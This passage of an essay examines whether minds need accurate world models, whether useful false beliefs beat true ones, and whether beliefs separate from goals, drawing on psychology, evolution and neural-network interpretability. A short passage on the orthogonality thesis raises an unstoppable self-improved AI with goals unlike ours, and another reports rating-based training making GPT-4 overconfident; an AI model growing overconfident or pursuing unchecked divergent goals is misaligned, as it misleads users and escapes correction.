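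The informative trials are those in which a volunteer picks a symbol, happens to reach the room it rarely leads to, and wins. A model-free chooser has learned only that picking this symbol was followed by a win, so he picks it again. A model-based chooser knows that the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning room, so he switches. The volunteers' behaviour mixed the two strategies. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but much less so if they had reached the room by the rare route.

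Many researchers took this to mean that people use both methods at once. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) disagree. When they explained the task more fully, with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed that someone who relies purely on a model but misunderstands the task can produce the mixed pattern. Conversely, Thomas Akam and colleagues (2015) showed that after enough practice, a habit such as "if I have just won in the second room, pick the second symbol" can look like planning. So the task is good evidence that people can use a model of their surroundings, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

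### Planning inside game players

Researchers can examine a neural network much more closely than a brain. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. The network's designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure, and trained it only by reward.

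Bush and colleagues first trained simple detectors on the network's internal activity. For each square, a detector could predict whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The network therefore contained a plan for the board, and the researchers could watch it extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drop routes that didn't work. When they altered the activity to represent a different plan, the network tended to follow the new plan, so Guthrie's objection has much less force here. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a network of the same type sometimes walks in circles at the start of levels where it benefits from extra time to compute.

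A chess network gives a similar result, which bears on Dreyfus's account of chess masters. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network from the program Leela when it had to choose moves without its usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a detector could identify the move the network would make after its opponent's reply with 92 percent accuracy. The network is looking ahead, even though its play looks like intuition from the outside.

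### Good directions from a bad map

Other networks perform well with a much poorer model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn and could find routes between pairs of junctions they had not seen together in training. The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions. It contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles and others that would have to pass over other streets.

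This map worked well until something disrupted the route. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on the shortest routes and replaced about 1 percent of its turns with other legal ones, as if a driver had met a closed road. The share of rides that ended at the right place fell from almost 100 percent to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys did far better, presumably because its training data showed what happens off the best routes. This agrees with the 2002 argument that a system needs correct information even about the options it won't take.

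In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues asked the same question about physics. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned something like Newton's law of gravity. But the formula that best described its answers made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula. The network had apparently learned many local patterns instead of one law.

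These findings show that impressive performance on familiar cases is poor evidence of an accurate model. They are consistent with the 2025 theorem, because a network that breaks down after one wrong turn isn't close to optimal at reaching a wide range of goals.

### What would settle the dispute

For a task like catching a ball, the dispute is nearly settled in the critics' favour, because the rule works and people's movements fit it. It is still unclear how much flexible behaviour depends on a model that the system itself uses. The most useful experiment would be to tell the system once that a bridge it can't see has closed. If it uses such a model, it should then change every route that used the bridge, including routes it has never taken, and leave the others unchanged.

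Success at this would not be enough, as the clever habits in the two-step task show, so the experimenter would also have to change the network's internal activity. In a navigation network, that means finding the activity that represents "the bridge is open", switching it to "closed" without changing the network's input, and checking whether its forecasts and routes change together. If only the routes changed, the activity would affect behaviour without being a belief about the bridge. If nobody could find such activity in a network that handled new closures and destinations as well as a good planner does, Brooks's claim that intelligent action doesn't need an inner model would hold well beyond robots that collect cans.

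## Whether true beliefs serve goals better than useful false ones

An inaccurate map can still give good directions, as Vafa and colleagues found with taxi routes in Manhattan. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal reproduce, whether or not they are true. A person might sensibly prefer a false belief that keeps her healthy to a true one that doesn't.

### Stich's case against truth

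The philosopher Stephen Stich defends a view like this in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He first asks what we value when we value truth. Whether a belief is true depends on what its concepts refer to, and concepts can be matched to things in more than one way. Suppose a lake on a distant planet holds a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. On a standard theory of reference, "water" refers to H₂O, so the belief that the lake is full of water is false. On another scheme, "water" refers to anything that behaves like water, and the same belief is what Stich would call TRUE*. Our intuitions favour the standard scheme, but Stich sees no reason to care more about having true beliefs than TRUE* ones.

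Stich also argues that true beliefs don't always help. *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) quotes his example of Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. If Harry had believed that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. Stich concludes that we should judge ways of thinking by how well they get us the things we value for their own sake. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) quotes him as saying that "there are no special cognitive or epistemological values. There are just values".

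The rationalists' slogan that "rationalists should win" sets much the same standard for choosing actions. Unlike Stich, they expect accurate beliefs to be the best way to meet it. Harry's bad luck doesn't count against this view, because Good's theorem guarantees only a better result on average. The argument about reference doesn't weaken the view much either, because someone who wants to know whether she can drink from the lake will do equally well with the true description or the TRUE* one, as long as both lead her to expect the right results.

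Sosis and Bishop also object that it is usually easier to tell whether a way of thinking produces true beliefs than whether it produces useful ones. For example, a student's belief about which summer class she would enjoy might determine whether she becomes an unhappy lawyer or a flourishing doctor, and nobody can foresee that. So even someone who cares only about usefulness may have no better method than to aim for truth.

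### Jumping at snakes

Stich also argues from evolution. An animal that wrongly takes a plant to be poisonous loses a meal, while one that wrongly takes it to be safe may die. Selection could therefore favour a system that often makes the less harmful mistake, even if it is less accurate overall. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea into error management theory, which they used to explain, for example, why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them.

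But an animal can act cautiously without believing anything false. Suppose a walker hears a rustle in the grass. If there is a snake and she stays where she is, it costs her 100. If she jumps and there is no snake, it costs her 1. When the probability of a snake is p, she should jump if

100p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/101

If 5 percent of rustles come from snakes, her average loss is 0.95 if she jumps and 5 if she stays still, so she should jump every time. Nineteen of every twenty jumps will be false alarms, but she can jump each time while correctly believing that there is probably no snake. McKay and Dennett make the same point about crossing a road. We look both ways even when we are almost sure that nothing is coming, and if we had to bet our lives on whether the road was clear, we would bet that it was.

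The difference between a cautious action and a false belief matters when the possible losses change. Suppose the walker is on a narrow ledge, where a needless jump means a loss of 50. With accurate probabilities, she should now jump only if the chance of a snake is above one in three, so she stays still, with an average loss of 5. A walker who believes that every rustle is a snake still jumps, with an average loss of 47.5.

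### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues more radically that natural selection tunes perception to payoffs and not to the truth. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that the payoff an animal gets from something depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the thing itself. In simulations that Hoffman ran with Justin Mark and Brian Marion (2010), animals that saw only what mattered for payoffs often drove animals that saw the truth to extinction, partly because seeing the truth took time and energy.

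In a typical game, two animals take turns to choose territories that hold between 0 and 100 units of some resource. The payoff peaks in the middle, since an animal with too little water dies of thirst and one with too much drowns. One simple payoff function of this shape is

payoff = 100 − 2 × |amount − 50|

Suppose all amounts are equally likely and an animal sees each territory as one of two colours. If it sees red below 50 and green above, it can tell which territories have more water, but both colours have an average payoff of 50, so they don't help it choose. If it sees green between 25 and 75 and red everywhere else, green averages 75 and red 25. When it is offered two random territories, at least one is green three times out of four, so it averages 62.5 by picking green whenever it can. It can no longer tell too little water from too much, although green still accurately indicates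 a moderate amount.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the idea into a theorem about two strategies that start with the same senses and the same knowledge. "Truth" works out the single likeliest state of the world behind each sensation, and chooses the sensation whose likeliest state has the higher payoff. "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs of all the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Their example has three foods and two sensations, which could be a sweet and a sour smell:

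| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smelling sweet | Chance of smelling sour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

A sweet smell most likely comes from B and a sour one from C. Truth compares B's payoff of 4 with C's payoff of 3, and picks the sweet food. But by Bayes' rule, the average payoffs are

sweet: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5

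sour: (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6

Fitness-only picks the sour food, which is more likely to be the valuable A.

Prakash and colleagues prove that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, where n is the number of possible sensations. This minimum is 80 percent for 11 sensations and 98 percent for 101. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only when both strategies have the same favourite territory, and the proof treats all possible pairs of favourites as equally likely. In a world where similar things have similar payoffs, the most likely state is a good guide to the average payoff, so the strategies should agree more often than the proof assumes.

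A bigger problem with using the theorem against the rationalists is that the winning strategy, Fitness-only, is the expected-utility rule, which works only if the animal has accurate probabilities for every state of the world. The losing strategy discards most of that information and acts on a single best guess. So the theorem supports acting on all of one's beliefs about the world, and doesn't show that false beliefs would do better. Prakash and colleagues say they gave both strategies this ability to infer the world's states to make them comparable. They think real perception works within an "interface" that need not resemble the world at all, but the theorem can't establish that, since the winning strategy still requires calculating the probabilities of the world's states.

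The simulation results depend on the shape of the payoffs. If the payoff simply rises with the amount of water, the useful scheme shows red below 50 and green above, and the scheme that marks moderate amounts is worthless. Prakash and colleagues reply, correctly, that payoffs with a peak are common in biology, but an animal also has more than one task. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations in which animals had many tasks but couldn't change their perception to suit each one. The animals that perceived the world accurately were the fittest.

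For example, suppose an animal choosing among territories sometimes needs a moderate amount of water and sometimes as much as possible. If it sees four colours, one for each quarter of the range, it still averages 62.5 when it needs a moderate amount and about 65.6 when it needs as much as possible. The colours also preserve the order of the amounts. Michael Anderson pointed out in 2015 that an animal that sees only "good" and "bad" amounts can also tell that its salt level is wrong, but not whether to look for more salt or avoid it.

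Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical account of this. An animal's loss from seeing two states as the same depends on the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over its tasks. For the lowest and highest quarters of the water range, the average payoffs are the same on the first task but differ by 75 on the second. If the tasks are equally common, the average squared difference is 75²/2, or about 2,800, so selection favours telling the two quarters apart. The animal loses nothing by missing distinctions that matter to none of its tasks. The result supports accuracy about whatever an animal's life depends on, up to the limits of its senses. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that in a changing environment even apparently useless information raises fitness, up to a point.

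### When accuracy doesn't pay

In the snake example, the walker gets accurate probabilities without any effort. If working out the chance of a snake lowered her payoff by 0.5 each time, and the chance was nearly always above 1 in 101, she would do better to jump at every rustle without thinking. Other calculations would take too long for anyone to finish. Sosis and Bishop cite Christopher Cherniak's estimate that checking 138 independent beliefs for consistency by listing every combination of truth values would take more than 20 billion years, even for a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton.

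Storing and updating beliefs also takes effort. In *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer describe someone who stores a separate belief about the position of each object on a table relative to every other. With ten objects there are 45 such beliefs, and moving one object can make nine of them false. Storing a few facts and working out the rest when needed is more efficient, but a limited mind will still keep some conclusions after the reasons for them are gone. It tolerates these errors because removing them would take too much effort, and it gains nothing from the fact that they are false.

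False beliefs can be more directly useful when other people can read our confidence. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others without giving themselves away. Suppose a builder is 60 percent sure that she can finish a house by June, and a client will hire only someone who seems 90 percent sure. If she can fake that confidence, she can keep her accurate belief and plan with it. If her doubts show in her voice, she needs the false belief to win the contract, but she may then promise her next client a start date she can't keep.

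A belief can also change the outcome it is about. Suppose a runner's chance of finishing a race is

0.3 + 0.4b

where b is the probability she gives to finishing. The only accurate belief is 50 percent, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If she could believe that her chance was 90 percent, it would really be 66 percent. Her belief would be false, and she would be more likely to finish because of it. Choosing the right action can't replace this benefit, as it could in the snake example, if the confidence itself gives her the extra energy.

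### McKay and Dennett's search

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs, or "misbeliefs", that evolution had favoured because the beliefs themselves were useful. They had to be useful systematically, which ruled out lucky accidents. Cautious behaviour that only looked like a false belief didn't count, and neither did false beliefs that were only by-products of a useful system. A smoke detector that gives some false alarms may be better than one that misses fires, but nobody benefits from the false alarms.

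They also argued that a useful falsehood can last only if the rest of the mind doesn't learn to correct for it. An alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead no longer gets its owner up early once the owner learns to allow for it. Brains make similar allowances. People who wear lenses that invert their vision are badly disabled at first but adjust within days.

McKay and Dennett rejected most proposed examples of useful false beliefs. They found no good evidence that delusions help people reproduce, or that religious belief evolved because fear of supernatural punishment made people cooperate. Placebos can help patients recover, but the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that this is a side effect of how the body manages its immune defences. On his account, the body holds back these defences, which use up its resources, until there are signs that help has arrived, and in the past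 such signs were usually reliable.

That left what the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown called "positive illusions". In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), they argued that mentally healthy people typically think too highly of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. Most people, even those in hospital after car accidents, think they drive better than average. In studies that McKay and Dennett cite, 95 percent of people rated their partner above the average partner, and 86 percent credited their children with more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs might keep couples together and help parents care for their children. A parent whose child really is exceptional gets the same benefit, so the usefulness of these beliefs doesn't depend on their being false.

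The evidence on health seemed even more direct. In a study of gay men with AIDS in the late 1980s, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. But the researchers couldn't assign whether men accepted death, and those who did may have noticed signs of decline that the measures missed.

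Millikan (2010) doubted that even positive illusions met the criteria. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, argued that people get most of their false beliefs from others and that few if any of these are adaptations. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also found the case for positive illusions weak, but thought that successful belief systems rely heavily on other falsehoods.

### Does overconfidence help?

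The case for positive illusions rests partly on people's tendency to rate themselves above average, which Ethan Zell and colleagues (2020) later confirmed in a meta-analysis covering more than 950,000 people. People who rate themselves this way aren't always mistaken. If 90 of 100 drivers have no accidents and the other ten have five each, the average is half an accident per driver, so 90 drivers are better than average.

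Taylor and Brown also relied on "depressive realism", the finding that depressed people judge their control over events more accurately than other people do. Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate it with two groups and found no link between depression and more accurate judgments of control.

People who overrate themselves tend to be happier, according to a meta-analysis of 299 samples by Michael Dufner and colleagues (2019). Studies that followed people over time suggested that the overrating came before the happiness. People who overrated themselves also made a better first impression, but this advantage disappeared once others knew them well. However, many such studies can't easily separate thinking too highly of oneself from simply thinking highly of oneself. Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2019) compared the two in 2,823 people, using tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Most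 measures of adjustment depended on how able people thought they were, whatever their real ability, and only a few showed a separate benefit from overestimating it. A less talented person might therefore need a false belief to get most of the benefit that a talented person could get from an accurate one.

The claims about physical health have less support. Mark Petticrew and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies of how cancer patients cope and found little good evidence that a fighting spirit or denial affects survival. The positive results came mostly from small or flawed studies. James Coyne and colleagues (2007) followed 1,093 patients with head and neck cancer, 646 of whom died, and found that emotional well-being didn't predict how long they lived. Optimists have fewer heart attacks and strokes on average, but researchers rarely check whether the optimists are wrong about their prospects.

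Experiments can show whether confidence causes success. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2015) made some participants more optimistic about a task. They kept trying for longer, but their performance improved less than people had predicted. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) found better evidence for Trivers's theory. Their participants took a difficult test, and some then learned they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This made them more overconfident, even in their private estimates. The researchers also raised some people's confidence with partly random feedback, which made them more persuasive.

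Overconfidence can lose people money when they have nobody to persuade. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) studied more than 66,000 American households with accounts at a discount broker. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year while the market returned 17.9 percent. Barber and Odean attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, although they didn't measure it.

### Choosing to be deceived

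Yudkowsky argues in *Doublethink* (2007) that someone who reads evidence like this can't rationally choose to become overconfident before her next job interview. His example is a driver who would be happier if he overrated his skill. To decide whether the happiness is worth the risk of a crash, he has to know how good a driver he really is. Once he knows, he can't hold the false belief unless he forgets both the truth and his decision to forget it. If he doesn't find out first, he doesn't know how much risk he is taking.

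This argument is a little too strong. The job applicant can learn from experiments that confidence helps people like her on average. She could then take a course that raises her confidence without first finding out how good she is, although she would risk the harm that overconfidence does in other decisions. People can also rely on someone else to know the truth. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her the odds, and the doctor can still use them to choose her treatment.

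The argument also doesn't apply when no one chooses the false belief. If parents who overrated their children had more surviving grandchildren, the bias could spread without anyone comparing it with the truth. But such selection favours what helped people reproduce in the past, which may not be what a person wants now. McKay and Dennett warn against confusing human happiness with genetic fitness. Someone who discovers that she has inherited such a bias still has to decide whether to correct for it, and Yudkowsky's argument then applies to her.

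Training can also produce useful errors that no one chose. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), after the language model had learned to predict text, its confidence in its answers to exam questions closely matched how often they were correct. Further training, which included rewards based on human ratings, made the match worse. If raters prefer confident answers, such rewards can favour overconfidence even though no rater wants it. This change in calibration doesn't prove that the model came to believe anything false, because it might still have contained the better estimates.

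A better experiment on people would separate false confidence from the behaviour that goes with it. Researchers could randomly divide people starting similar businesses into three groups. The first would get feedback that made them overestimate their chances, the second would get accurate feedback, and the third would get accurate feedback plus training to work as hard and speak as confidently as the first. None of the experiments above included a group like the third. The researchers would use private bets to measure what the founders really believed, and would follow them for several years, recording successes, lost savings and other jobs turned down. If the first group did better than the third, the false belief itself would have helped. If the two did equally well, founders could keep their accurate beliefs and copy the confident behaviour, as the walker does when she jumps at a rustle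 that she thinks is probably the wind.

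## Whether a mind divides into beliefs and goals

The walker's estimate of the danger is separate from how badly she wants to avoid a bite. The rationalists assume throughout that one part of a mind holds its model of the world, another holds what the mind wants, and either can change while the other stays the same. If the airline cancels a driver's flight, she no longer wants to reach the airport, but she knows as much about the roads as she did before.

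### From Hume to Savage

The division between beliefs and goals goes back at least to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can show that fire burns, but knowing this keeps your hand out of the fire only if you dislike being burnt. He called reason "the slave of the passions", and thought it could correct a desire only by exposing a false belief behind it. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

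In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter", but the man buys margarine. The man has made a mistake in his shopping, and the detective has made a mistake in his record. Goals are like the man's list, and beliefs are like the detective's record.

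The statistician Leonard Savage gave the division between beliefs and goals a mathematical form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), developing an idea that Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. Savage started from a person's choices alone. Suppose she can compare any two actions, her preferences never go round in a circle, and when she compares two actions she ignores any circumstances in which they would have the same result. Savage proved that if she also meets a few more technical conditions, she chooses as if she had a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every outcome, and always maximized expected utility.

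To find the driver's probability that a bridge is open, you could offer her a choice between £100 if it is open and £100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she prefers the bet on the bridge when 69 balls are red but the bet on the urn when 71 are, her probability is about 70 percent. You could measure her utilities in a similar way. If she is indifferent between arriving late for certain and a 60 percent chance of arriving on time with a 40 percent chance of not arriving, then arriving late is worth 60 on a scale from 0 (not arriving) to 100 (arriving on time).

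But a mind that Savage's formula can represent doesn't necessarily contain a probability and a utility. Suppose the driver is indifferent between getting £100 if the bridge is open and getting £100 if it is closed. Savage's method gives her a probability of one half that it is open. But she would make the same choices if she were two-thirds confident that it was open and money were worth half as much to her in that case, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. Savage ruled this out by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the state of the world, but we can't confirm that assumption from her choices.

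A printed list of choices can also meet all of Savage's conditions. Like the delivery robot's table of buttons, the list contains no probabilities, so to reflect a lower probability for the bridge, you would have to rewrite every entry that depends on it. In a mind that actually contained separate beliefs and goals, changing the belief about the bridge would change all those choices.

Real people often break the conditions. Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both of those bets include yellow, so this preference suggests that they think black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Savage's theorem describes how a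 coherent person would choose, so finding out what is in a real person's mind takes other evidence.

### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

If beliefs and goals are separate parts, a given set of beliefs should be able to combine with many different goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky already separated the question of creating a mind from the question of whether it would be benevolent. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the orthogonality thesis, in 2012. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

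A chess program makes the thesis plausible. If a programmer reverses the scores it gives to positions, the program looks for ways to lose, using the same search and the same knowledge of how the pieces move. Muehlhauser and Helm discuss what this could mean for an AI that had improved itself until nobody could stop it, and write that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours.

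The "almost" covers some exceptions. A very small mind has no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself. Some philosophers reject Hume's view and hold that anyone who fully understood that an action was wrong would have some motive to avoid it. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a planner could predict everything about an action, including that people would call it wrong, and give that fact no weight when scoring the action.

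The thesis is only about which minds are possible. One workable design with a replaceable goal is enough to support it, even if human brains work quite differently. The thesis leaves open which goals a particular training method would produce.

### Preferences as predictions

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed a theory, active inference, that treats a preference as a kind of prediction. On this theory, the brain predicts a body temperature of about 37 degrees. When it senses 36 degrees, it could remove the mismatch by revising the prediction, but instead it makes the body shiver, which makes the prediction come true. The brain moves an arm in a similar way, by predicting how the arm will feel when it reaches a cup. Reflexes then contract the muscles until the feeling matches the prediction.

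The theory's main attraction is economy. Perception changes predictions to fit the world and action changes the world to fit predictions, so both reduce the same mismatch, and the brain needs no separate store of desires. The theory also offers a reason why animals explore. An animal should choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

G(a) = Σ Q(o | a) log₂ [Q(o | a) / P(o)] + Σ Q(s | a) H(o | s)

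Here a is a plan, o is a possible observation and s is a state of the world. Q gives the probabilities the animal expects if it follows the plan, while P(o) is its built-in prediction, which serves as its preference. The first sum, called risk, measures how much the expected observations differ from the preferred ones. The second sum, called ambiguity, is the average of H(o | s) over the states the animal expects. H(o | s) is how uncertain, in bits, the animal would still be about what it will observe if it knew the state.

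One objection is that an animal that wants to avoid surprises should find a dark room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark (2012) replied that an animal is built to predict the things that keep its kind alive, which do not include starving in the dark. Suppose an animal is built to predict a 90 percent chance of being fed and a 10 percent chance of being hungry. In the dark room it will certainly be hungry, but if it goes out, it has an 80 percent chance of finding food.

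| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 3.32 bits | 0 | 3.32 bits |
| Go out | 0.06 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.79 bits |

The animal should still go out even though the room is perfectly predictable and so has no ambiguity, which answers the objection. But if the two built-in figures were swapped, so that the animal predicted hunger with a probability of 90 percent, staying would score 0.15 bits and going out about 2.69, and the animal should stay. The built-in prediction therefore functions as a desire.

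The formula also turns out to be close to the expected-utility rule. With some algebra, it becomes

G(a) = − Σ Q(o | a) log₂ P(o) − (expected information about s)

If we define the utility of an observation as log₂ P(o), the first term is expected utility with its sign reversed. An animal that minimizes G therefore maximizes expected utility plus a bonus for information. Under Good's theorem, information has value only when it could change a choice, but this bonus applies even when there is nothing left to decide. Consistent with this bonus, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) found that monkeys chose to see in advance how large a drink they would get, though they could not change it. An ordinary utility function could also fit this result if monkeys like knowing for its own sake.

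Brains may well use similar machinery for predicting and for wanting, as active inference claims, but its formula still has a separate term for each. An animal that fails to find food should lower Q, its forecast of being fed. If it also lowered P(o), which represents its preference for being fed, it would stop looking for food.

### Organisms as bundles of responses

A more radical alternative is that minds have no general goals at all, only a large collection of responses that worked in the past. Yudkowsky's own *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* gives this view some support. It argues that people don't pursue the evolutionary success of their genes. Taste buds led our ancestors to sugar and fat, which were scarce. They still lead us to ice cream, although the extra calories now do harm. Yudkowsky argues that anyone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a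 cookie unless they were starving.

Yudkowsky compares this to a screwdriver. One designed to turn screws with cross-shaped slots won't change shape to fit a flat slot, because its purpose was in the designer's mind and not in the metal. Evolution, unlike the designer, had no mind to hold a purpose. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who coined the phrase, explaining that natural selection can't "see" an individual in a particular situation and adjust its behaviour to suit.

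This argument shows that evolution's "goal" is not ours, which is why Bensinger tells readers to improve their minds by the standard of their own goals rather than evolution's. It doesn't show that we have no goals, and in Yudkowsky's own account of the taste bud, a desire for chocolate leads to a plan for getting some. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* quotes a useful middle position, which is that simple animals evolved fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, while more complicated animals evolved drives, such as hunger, and have to work out how to satisfy them, for example by taking a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge.

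Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in a series of online essays in 2022, gives learning a larger role. A "shard" is a piece of mental machinery that becomes active in certain situations and favours certain actions. When a toddler happens to drink juice, the sugar triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. At first the resulting shard may only make the child grab a juice pouch in front of her. Later it can favour any plan that she expects to end in juice, and compete with shards that favour other plans. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet has described something similar in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of its brain put in "bids" to flee, feed or mate, and a central structure lets the strongest bid control the muscles.

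This would explain why people care about different things at work and at home. One critic pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable in twin studies, which seems odd if values are learned. Turner replied that genes could influence how a brain learns without specifying what it will value. Critics have also asked for mathematics exact enough to yield predictions, and complained that the theory renames old ideas.

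Shard theory is partly compatible with the rationalist picture because it still separates beliefs from goals. To favour plans that end in juice, a shard has to use the child's beliefs about where juice is. On this account, one body of beliefs serves many goals, which matter at different times, rather than a single utility function.

Turner and colleagues (2023) found an example in a small neural network trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They identified 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing the activity there, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. This gave them partial control over the network's goal without damaging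 its ability to navigate.

### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists have run a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on animals for over forty years. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food and wants it should press less once it no longer wants that food, while a rat pressing only out of habit should carry on. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes the classic experiments.

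Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet, and gave them a second type for free. Then, away from the lever, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two types. In a later test, rats that had learned to dislike the food they worked for pressed the lever significantly less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing it that it led to food they now disliked. They had to combine what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike.

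In a second study, Adams (1982) rewarded some rats for 100 lever presses and others for 500 before making the food unpleasant. The first group then pressed less, while the second pressed as much as if the food were still good. After enough practice, the rats seemed to press out of habit rather than because of a belief and a goal.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) found that the two kinds of control depend on different parts of the rat's brain. Damage to one part of the frontal cortex made rats act out of habit even after little training. Damage to a neighbouring part kept rats sensitive to the value of the food even after a lot of training.

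Later experiments suggested that the effect of practice was less simple. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats trained with a choice of two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. The way a lever delivers rewards may also matter. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi et al., 2017) used a lever that delivered rewards after random intervals averaging a minute, so pressing faster brought little extra. Rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) made the food depend on the number of presses, and the rats' sensitivity appeared to grow with practice. Rats working for alcohol in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like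 behaviors in rats* (2022) were still sensitive after more than 100 sessions.

Wanting also has to be learned to some extent. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their lever pressing for food pellets unless they have already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. The rats apparently had to learn that the food was worth less to them in that state. The value of a goal can therefore depend on experience, much as a belief does, which is closer to shard theory than to a fixed utility function.

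### The difficulty with people

Klossek and colleagues adapted the test for 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to start clips from two cartoons. The researchers then showed three clips from one cartoon five times, until the children were presumably tired of it. Children who had been free to choose between the butterflies during training now preferred the butterfly that started clips from the other cartoon. Children who had seen only one butterfly at a time showed no such preference, and long practice can't be the reason, because they had watched just ten clips of each cartoon.

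Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported the first clear effect of long practice in adults, who pressed keys for snacks and then ate one snack until they were sick of it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing for it. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to produce such an effect. Two of them closely copied Tricomi's. In one, the short-trained group averaged about 1,900 presses and the long-trained group about 8,600; in the other, the averages were about 2,100 and 11,400. Both times, the data were nearly four times as probable if the length of training made no difference as if it did. In a faster test at the end of the second experiment, people pressed on average 22 times out of 27 for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3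 times for the other.

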